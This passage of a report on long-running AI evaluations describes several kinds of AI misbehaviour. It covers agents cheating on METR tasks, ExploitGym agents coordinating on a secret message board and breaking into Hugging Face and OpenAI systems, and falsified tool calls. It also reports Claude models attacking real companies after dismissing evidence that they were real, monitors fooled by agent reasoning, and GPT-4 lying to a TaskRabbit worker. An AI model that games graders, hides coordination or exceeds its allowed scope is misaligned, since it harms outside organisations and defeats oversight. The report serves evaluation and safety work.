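| Compacted history | Whether compaction makes violations more common |
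| Compacted history with the rule restored | Whether losing the rule explains those violations |

The evaluator should also vary where the rule appears, who states it and how much reasoning the model may do. A harmless task of the same length would show whether the agent can still work properly. Without this check, an evaluator could mistake Grok 4 Fast's inability to finish anything, or GPT-4.1 nano's confusion, for safe behaviour.

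Each version needs many runs. Chen saw no violations in 27 runs per model with the rule in view, but for a single model that result is compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a violation. If each run fills a million-token window once, 300 runs would cost roughly $1,200 with Claude Opus 5.5 at list prices, and less if the provider discounts repeated text. Wang and colleagues considered million-token tests too expensive after spending about $800 on histories of 220,000 tokens, but a large developer could easily afford them.

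Evaluators can save money by writing one long history and reusing it with different rules. This works for testing memory and compaction, although an invented history leaves out any habits the agent would have picked up from its own earlier replies. It works much less well for testing persistence, because the agent has to meet a real barrier and have time to look for ways around it.

Those tests have to run for as long as the agent will run in practice, and record when the first violation occurs. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work. A one-hour test would almost always find nothing, but over 100 hours the agent would have a 63% chance of breaking a rule at least once.

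## What goes wrong in evaluations that run for hours?

A model can finish a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge in seconds, and evaluators only have to grade the letters it chose. An agent that works on a target for two days has time to search for the grading code or find a way out of the test network, and its transcript can be longer than anyone will read. Long tests are also expensive to write and run. Evaluators had all of these problems in 2026, and one evaluation ended in a break-in at an outside company.

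### Cheating on the score

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. By this definition, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

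The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope *β* of 0.5, fitting a curve to each of these rates alone gives horizons of 2, 14 and 174 hours. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, so the short ones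 make the estimate more stable, but it has few long ones, and cheating on those can still change the result a lot.

Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way. Counting it as success gives credit for something the task was not designed to measure. Leaving the runs out probably makes the model look better than it is, since models may cheat most on tasks they can't solve. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

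METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is probably right, but it rests on extrapolation rather than direct measurement.

The usual remedy is to check the runs. METR flags suspicious ones with language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several people then decide how to score them. This is partly why an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators can also fix the bug and rerun the task, or state the rules more clearly, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

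METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI would probably also notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer violations, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them.

### Leaving the test environment

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string. Some agents had enough budget to work for days, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared software service. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and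 datasets, where they ran code on servers and obtained some private data.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw did not allow an attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

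The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without attacking anything, but after reading the benchmark's paper, they expected the grader to check how they had obtained the strings. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the agents obtained the strings, so they could have submitted them on the first day and received full marks.

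The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined anyway, though a few refused. The board also undermined the evaluation's measurements, since agents that share discoveries can get further than any could alone.

OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which also erased the board, and resumed testing. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI discovered the attack only after another alert on 19 July. By then, the agents had also broken into OpenAI's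 own research systems.

This evaluation ran without the monitors OpenAI used on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. In a later test, giving the model ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions made it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

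*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems months earlier, but no one had noticed.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents Anthropic found, and it later found a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by Irregular had left internet access on. Seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, reached real systems.

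Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from various points in the transcript.

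Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. After further study, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken reckless steps to finish the task. In experiments with edited versions of the Mythos 5 transcript, stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement about internet access still mattered because it gave the models an excuse to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

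Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the remedies. The company paused its cyber evaluations, then resumed them with software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the run and alerts a person. Its partners must now keep tests off the internet by default, confirm that each challenge is solvable, and tell the model which systems are in scope. Prompts should include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a statement that the model has no access.

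### Reading the record

Transcripts can reveal what scores alone don't, such as when a low score has a cause other than low ability. UK AISI found this in 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times. Many ran to more than 10,000 words. If they all did, a person reading 250 words a minute would need over two years of full-time work to finish them.

In about 30% of its attempts, one model did almost nothing but refuse. It often submitted the refusal as its answer, and it called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. If a model refuses in 30% of its attempts and succeeds in 40% of the others, its overall success rate is 28%.

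Other faults were less obvious. Three models called a tool in fewer than three-quarters of their messages, often because they started writing long summaries or asking the user for help. Two reasoning models hardly reasoned, even though UK AISI had set reasoning to high. A better prompt or scaffold may fix such faults. UK AISI ran its keyword searches and language-model checks on only a subset of the transcripts, so it could not say exactly how common each fault was.

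Reading a sample is enough to find common faults like these, but not rare ones. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six involved a break-in. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

The first review missed the fourth incident because it did not collect some of the transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Scanning first makes a search of that size practical, but Claude could not catch anything the scan had discarded. For example, if the scan keeps 95% of incidents and Claude recognises 90% of those, the search finds about 86%.

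A model that reads a transcript may also accept the agent's account of events. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They had Sol agents read the transcripts and the message board, which used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents overlooked a lot of data, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

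The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. At least 96 contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the grader. Automated readers also tend to miss more as transcripts get longer. Evaluators can measure how much a reader misses by planting known violations at different points in real transcripts and counting how many it finds.

### Running out of tasks

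METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The cause is a shortage of long tasks. A March research note from METR (2026) reports that none of the roughly 230 tasks in its suite at the time took a person more than 30 hours. Failures on hard tasks limit how high the estimate of a model's time horizon can go, so the uncertainty interval widens once the model solves most of them. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

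Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $720,000, and only successful attempts count towards the estimate of how long a task takes. Many experienced programmers would also have to give up their jobs to take part. METR's November suite contains longer tasks, but the length of the tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, making tasks ten times as long keeps a suite useful for only about another year.

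*MirrorCode* avoids the cost of timing people by estimating how long they would take, but these estimates can be very uncertain. Its estimate for rebuilding gotree ranges from 2 to 17 weeks.

Running the models costs money too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 a run. But the cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark varied by a factor of about 10,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks, at over $2,200 with the most expensive model it lists.

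*EarlyEval* proposes stopping a run once its outcome is predictable. Its classifiers predict success or failure from the agent's actions so far, the text of the run and information about the correct solution. They were not trained on any runs by the agent under test. On three benchmarks, stopping early saved many steps and tokens and largely preserved the agents' success rates and rankings.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models can use the results from the first 5, 10, 15 or 20% of a run's budget to predict the best score at later points. The researchers compare the forecast's error with the error from assuming that the score will not improve again. That assumption has no error for runs that do stop improving, so the researchers exclude those runs from the comparison and report them separately. Evaluators need those results too, because a forecast that wrongly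 predicts a late improvement would lead them to pay for a long run that reveals nothing new.

How early a forecast becomes useful depends on the task. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents tried to make AI software run faster. The median run reached 90% of its final performance after using 11.5% of its budget on individual modules, but 40.8% on whole systems. In 90% of runs, the best score still improved during the second half.

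Several short runs can't always replace a long one. *Infrathon* compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter ones, using the same total computing time. The long run did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a study of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but later fell behind.

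### Are long tests worth the risk?

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by using shorter tests in sealed environments. To test one stage of an intrusion, for example, they could start the agent halfway through with the passwords it would already have collected. Such tests are cheaper, produce shorter transcripts and give the agent less time to look for a way out. CSIS argues that, after the recent containment failures, evaluators should not try to reproduce dangerous settings perfectly and should disclose how this limits their tests.

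The main argument against relying on short tests is that they miss abilities that appear only over a whole task. For example, UK AISI found that larger token budgets let models solve hacking tasks that none had solved before. Testing each stage separately also can't show whether an agent would recover from an early mistake and still finish the task.

Sealed tests are weaker evidence about propensity. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment as severe as in the four incidents. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which leaves some doubt about what they would do on the real internet.

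Long tests still seem worth running, because companies already let agents work for days, and a failure in a well-contained test does less harm than the same failure in real use. Run length was only part of what went wrong in 2026. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents used previously unknown flaws to get past the controls, but the tests also included unsolvable tasks, relied on a shared service and lacked adequate monitoring. Evaluators can fix all three problems without shortening the test.

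Evaluators can also do fewer runs. AISI needed only ten attempts per model to show that some models could take over its simulated network, and people can supervise ten runs far more closely than tens of thousands.

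## Was longer context the cause, or something else?

Longer context windows clearly enabled one new danger, jailbreaks that rely on hundreds of examples. For most other dangers, such as searching large codebases for flaws, training and spending on computation seem to have mattered more. The evidence is incomplete because windows, training and spending all grew between 2023 and 2026, and few experiments changed one while holding the others fixed.

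### Five possible causes

Longer advertised context windows were only one of five changes that happened together. Models also got better at using the text in their windows. Scaffolds got better at managing context through compaction, saved notes and sub-agents. Developers trained models on long agentic tasks, and evaluators and users let a single run use far more tokens.

Models can get better at long-context tasks without a larger window. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests, gives scores on GraphWalks, which fills the context with a network of linked points. One version asks the model to list every point exactly a given number of links from a starting point. With about a million tokens of input, Opus 4.6 scored 16.3 out of 100, Opus 4.7 scored 40.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both had million-token windows, so the improvement came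 from using the window better.

The same system card includes ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 79% to 88% when its limit increased from one episode of up to a million tokens to five such episodes. The gain came from using more tokens, with no change in the context window. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists ProgramBench under "Long context", so a test's category is a poor guide to what caused an improvement.

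The causes also strengthen one another. Epoch AI points out that a larger window allows longer attempts during reinforcement learning, so it can improve a model even if users never fill the window. A better-trained model can then write better summaries and make better use of a larger budget.

### What a larger window adds

The case that longer context was the cause is strongest for many-shot jailbreaking, because all the examples have to fit in one call. Someone with a short window could not make up for it by using more tokens over many calls. Compaction would probably not help either, because it would replace the examples with a summary saying that an assistant had answered harmful questions.

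Agents need context for a different reason. After an exploit fails, an agent needs the error message, the code it ran and some record of what it has already tried. Epoch AI argues that keeping corrections in the context could help a model avoid repeating its mistakes, and that a text summary may lose the details of how to do a task. It also notes that models sometimes keep returning to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users start a new conversation.

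A small window could hurt an agent by forcing it to summarize its context more often, with a risk of losing information each time. Suppose the agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions, each step adds 2,000, and each summary brings the context back to 10,000. A run of 1,200 steps needs about 20 summaries if the scaffold summarizes at 130,000 tokens, and about 120 if it summarizes at 30,000. If each summary had a 99% chance of keeping a password the agent needs, the password would survive the whole run about 82% of the time with 20 summaries and 30% with 120. The smaller context would be much cheaper, though, because the agent would read about 23 million tokens instead of 83 million.

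*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of window size directly by giving three models the same tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as finding contacts or changing a calendar, with windows of 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The scaffold summarised older history when the window was nearly full.

| Model | Search tasks, 32K | Search tasks, 200K | Execution tasks, 32K | Execution tasks, 200K |
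|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 87.6% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.9% | 90.2% | 67.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 77.0% | 81.3% | 58.4% | 70.1% |

The smaller window lowered all six scores, by 2 to 12 points. Each score is uncertain by 3 to 7 points, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but a real effect is likely because all six scores fell. The models partly compensated by running more Python scripts to filter tool results. These tasks were short enough that the scaffold never had to summarise the full history with the 200,000-token window, so a small window might lower scores more on tasks that last for days.

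In some cases, a much larger context than 32,000 tokens still helps. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used one scaffold and varied the context length at which it compacted between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. On PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published AI research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 38% with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 60% at 260,000 and above.

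Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run. The PaperBench results came from only three research papers, with two runs of each per setting, so they could have missed small effects. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows have had more training in continuing from summaries. If either is right, the context an agent needs for a given task may shrink as models improve.

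### How far context management can replace a larger window

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of a larger window with compaction. It tests a version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on two sets of programming and command-line tasks with an 80,000-token window, a 160,000-token window, and the smaller window with up to three compactions. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, either in the larger window or in the smaller one with compaction.

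| Model and context | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 80K, no compaction | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| Untrained, 160K, no compaction | 59.5% | 20.6% |
| Untrained, 80K with compaction | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained and tested at 160K, no compaction | 64.0% | 22.1% |
| Trained and tested at 80K with compaction | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Here "untrained" means before this additional reinforcement learning. Doubling the window and adding compaction each produced about the same small gain, which could be chance because repeated results varied by about two points. Training added more, especially when the model learned to write summaries as well as to act on them. Compaction also let the agent work through up to four 80,000-token contexts, or 320,000 tokens, compared with 160,000 for the larger window. The comparison therefore shows that a small window can match a larger one if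 the agent is allowed to work longer.

Agents can also do very long runs with contexts far below the advertised limit. The agents that McFadyen and colleagues tested used up to 30 million tokens while their contexts were held near 130,000. UK AISI also relied on compaction in its hacking tests.

Anthropic kept the context even shorter when it tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The scaffold compacted the context at 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the model's window, and allowed up to 10 million tokens in total. With this setup, the model achieved the highest published score at the time. According to *Slipstream* (2026), working agent systems often compact well before the window is full because models get worse as their contexts grow.

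Keeping more history can make an agent worse. Froger and colleagues had models fix up to 40 software problems in one session, then compared the results with those from using a new session for each problem. With a 200,000-token window, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 points lower in the long session, Opus 4.6 scored 0.8 lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro 6.1 lower. With a million-token window, which kept nearly all the history, the drops were 4.3, 7.1 and 15.1 points. The earlier problems often had little to do with the current one, so a full record might be more useful in an intrusion in which every step builds on the last.

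*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) found a similar effect with much larger numbers. An agent with its full history scored 71.0% and used about 1.5 million tokens. Keeping only a short window of recent history raised the score to 79.0%. Adding short summaries raised it to 91.6%, with about 553,000 tokens, almost two-thirds fewer than with the full history.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *ReSum* (2025) tested a web-search agent with five context limits up to 128,000 tokens. Summarising helped at every limit, and most at the smallest. But the agent without summaries had to stop when its context was full, so the agent with summaries also worked longer. Anthropic's scores on DeepSearchQA, another search test, have the same problem. Opus 4.6 scored up to 91.3 with compaction in February and 88.7 without it in May, but the May runs also had a smaller token budget.

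*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) notes that researchers testing context management usually change other parts of the scaffold at the same time. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) instead takes successful agent runs, compacts the context into a summary partway through, and checks whether the agent can still finish. Because the task and the earlier work stay the same, failures are easier to attribute to the summary.

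### One agent or several

Together, sub-agents can take in more text than any one of them could hold. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% with a coordinating agent that handed out research to sub-agents, each with a 200,000-token context. That was 2.8 points above its best single-agent result.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 compares more arrangements:

| Arrangement | BrowseComp score | Context and token limits |
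|---|---|---|
| One agent | 84.3% | Compaction at 200K, 10 million tokens in total |
| Team of five equal agents | 85.4% | Compaction at 100K, 1 million tokens each |
| Coordinator with sub-agents | 88.5% | 200K per sub-agent, no token limit for the coordinator |

The team of five took a fifth of the single agent's time but used more tokens on average, even though its total limit was lower. The coordinator's higher score could come from separate contexts, more tokens, or a good division of the problem. An earlier result suggests that the extra tokens explain much of the difference. Chroma cites an internal Anthropic evaluation in which several agents outperformed one by 90% on research tasks, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

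Using several agents may also improve speed more than ability. On ProgramBench, a team of three reached a score of 60% about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, but the final scores were about the same. Salle and colleagues did not compare sub-agents with the best compaction method in the same scaffold, leaving that to future work, so it is unclear how much separate contexts add beyond good summaries and a larger budget.

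### Training and spending

Froger and colleagues also isolated the effect of training on long sessions. They trained two versions of Muse Glimmer-30B, a Meta model, on the same kind of assistant tasks, one with separate tasks and the other with tasks grouped into long sessions. They tested both on software problems, which neither had seen in this training. Working in one long session lowered the score by 21.9 points for the version trained on separate tasks and by 6.0 points for the one trained on sessions. That version also tested its code more often, so the training seems to have taught it to check its work as well as to cope with a long history.

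Newer models do better even when the scaffold stays the same. McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of their analysis, including the hacking puzzles, and solved tasks more consistently on all but the medical benchmark. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview got further than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones with the same budget.

A larger token budget helps only if the model can use it. On BrowseComp, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens substantially improved Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on very hard questions, but Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing. With the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5. The larger budget therefore explains some of each Opus model's improvement, but not the gap between the two.

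These results suggest that training made agents capable of long tasks, while compaction and larger budgets let them use that ability. Larger windows helped, partly by making the training easier, but returns seem to diminish well before a million tokens. The main weakness in this conclusion is that nearly all the controlled comparisons use software, research or web-search tasks. UK AISI's published results for The Last Ones vary the model and the budget but don't compare window sizes.

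### Would a small window have prevented the dangers?

One way to judge the role of longer context in each danger is to ask whether a 32,000-token window with good compaction would have prevented it. Some of the answers below are judgements, because few researchers have tested a window that small.

| Threat | Would it have prevented this? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with hundreds of examples | Yes | Prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, and 32,000 would hold about 120 examples, not the 256 that worked consistently on Claude 2.0 |
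| Learning a skill from documents | Partly | A scientific abstract fits easily, but a 50,000-token extract from the Kalamang grammar does not |
| Finding flaws in large codebases | Probably no | Agents found serious flaws by searching projects in pieces, though not with 32,000-token windows |
| Long software and research tasks | Partly | The smaller window cost 2 to 12 points on short assistant tasks |
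| Taking over a network | Unknown | UK AISI used compaction, but its published range results don't compare window sizes |
| Surviving and copying itself | Unknown | RepliBench tested separate steps rather than a long run at different window sizes |
| Losing track of rules | No | More compaction gives a rule more chances to disappear |
| Working around restrictions | Unknown | OpenAI linked the behaviour to persistence and forgetting, but published no comparison of window sizes |
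| Reinforcing delusions | No | Models failed in 16-turn conversations, which would usually fit |

Longer context windows were the cause only for the longest jailbreaks. Attacks with far fewer examples worked on small open models, and prompts of that length would still fit in a shorter window.

A smaller window would probably make agents lose track of their rules more often, because their context would have to be summarized more often. ProgramBench states three rules against cheating, and Salle and colleagues found that on average about one was missing after the first summary and about two by the tenth. In real programming sessions, summaries lost 37% of users' instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6% of their descriptions of what to build. An agent may therefore keep working effectively after a summary while ignoring the limits it was given. Storing the rules outside the summary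 avoids this with a window of any size.

### Window size as a trigger for new tests

A rule that a developer must repeat its dangerous-capability tests whenever it releases a model with a larger window would be easy to check, but it would miss most of the relevant changes. It would not have required new tests between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, despite the large improvement on million-token inputs. Llama 4 Scout would have needed extensive tests under the same rule, even though its 10-million-token window was far longer than the text it could use well.

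Developers should still repeat tests of many-shot jailbreaks and of what a model can learn from documents when the context window grows, because those risks depend directly on how much fits in one prompt. For agents, developers would do better to track performance on a small, fixed set of long tasks drawn from the threat models, and to run the full tests if the score rises by more than an agreed amount, whatever the reason.

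Scaffolds need the same attention as models, because a better scaffold can make a model more capable after release. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the acting model and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified with its own summaries and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. Salle and colleagues made their changes in OpenCode, a scaffold that anyone can download and modify. Someone who wants to misuse a model could do the same, so a developer can't prevent these improvements by leaving its own product unchanged.

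Evaluators also can't assume one context-management method suits every model. When Salle and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 59% to 43%, while Opus 4.6 showed no clear change. An evaluator who used that method for both models would have underestimated GPT-5.4. Testing several methods costs more, but evaluators can use a cheap set of tasks to find the best one for each model before starting the expensive runs.

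The most useful comparison would be to run one model on one cyber range with contexts limited to 32,000, 130,000 and a million tokens, using the same total budget and ten attempts at each limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so at that price the 30 attempts would cost only about $5,000, although the price would vary with context length. If the agent took over the network as often with 32,000 tokens as with a million, that would show that the smaller window wasn't preventing the attack.

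## How has the list of dangers under test changed since 2023?

Most of the dangers evaluators test for in 2026 were already on published lists in 2023. The tests have changed more than the lists. In 2023, evaluators could question a model or walk it through a few steps, and now they can let it attempt a whole network intrusion. Sabotage by the model and automated AI research have become central concerns, while some companies have dropped persuasion from their lists.

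### What evaluators tested in 2023 and 2024

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The testers put an early version in a simple loop that let it run code and reason in writing. The tasks included phishing a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA for it.

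According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, testers found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. However, they could not fine-tune it, and OpenAI noted that the released version had a longer context than the one they tested, which was relevant to some of the weaknesses they had seen. The negative result was therefore already slightly out of date at GPT-4's release.

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. They focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their cyber entry already covered finding flaws, making good decisions inside a network, evading defenders, and planting subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant. Nobody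 could seriously test most of these cyber skills on models that had context windows of a few thousand tokens and lost track after a few steps.

The 2023 entry on long-horizon planning covered the ability to make plans with many interdependent steps, in unfamiliar settings, without relying heavily on trial and error. The last condition now looks too strict, since the agents that took over AISI's simulated networks were allowed to retry failed steps.

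*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, March 2024) turned part of this list into repeatable tests. It tested Gemini 1.0 models, which had 32,000-token windows, in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning (whether an agent can reason about and modify itself when that helps with a task). In one persuasion test, the model tried to talk paid participants into giving part of a bonus to charity. The cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, and the models solved some easy ones but none of the harder set from the training site Hack The Box. Agents completed some steps of self-proliferation but were far from completing the whole process.

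Phuong and colleagues found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Persuasion and deception looked the most mature. This is roughly what one would expect from models with short contexts and little training as agents, since a conversation takes only a few thousand tokens.

| Danger | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Questions and a phishing exercise | Puzzles and short code samples | Whole networks and real codebases |
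| Self-replication | A few steps with human help | Separate tasks divided into steps | Harder separate tasks, but no published test of long survival |
| Automated AI research | Named, with few tests | Not among Google DeepMind's four areas | Tasks lasting hours or days, and measurements of a company's rate of progress |
| Biological weapons | Questions to the model | Not among the four areas | Knowledge tests and laboratory trials |
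| Persuasion | Named | Conversations with paid participants | Contests with experts and a field experiment |
| Sabotage by the model | Named, as deception and situational awareness | Self-reasoning tasks | Hidden-goal tests, monitoring and reviews of real incidents |

### What the current frameworks track

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and put long-range autonomy, sandbagging and self-replication in a group of risks it studies without full thresholds.

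Google DeepMind, by contrast, left persuasion out of its first Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and added it later. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to a list of weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It also discusses models that might resist human control. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. UK AISI tests in much the same areas, and also tests how well developers' safeguards resist attack. None of these lists includes political strategy, which was a separate entry in 2023.

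Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised around misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic called the misalignment category "sabotage" in its February report. Neither persuasion nor cyberattack has its own threat model in the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own, but still finds the omission odd.

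The thresholds in these frameworks describe outcomes. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives the company's lower biology threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Neither that definition nor OpenAI's definition of critical cyber capability includes a token budget or a run length.

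This omission matters a good deal for cyber evaluations, where the budget can determine whether a model takes over a test network at all. Two developers with different budgets could apply the same threshold to the same model in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. The EU code calls for enough computing power to allow sufficiently long runs but gives no figure. Anthropic's October 2024 policy came closer, with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but human working time doesn't determine how long the agent may run.

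METR's rule of tying the budget to the cost of human labour should last longer than a fixed token budget, because it adjusts when tokens get cheaper. Frameworks could include such a rule without rewriting any thresholds.

### How Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough

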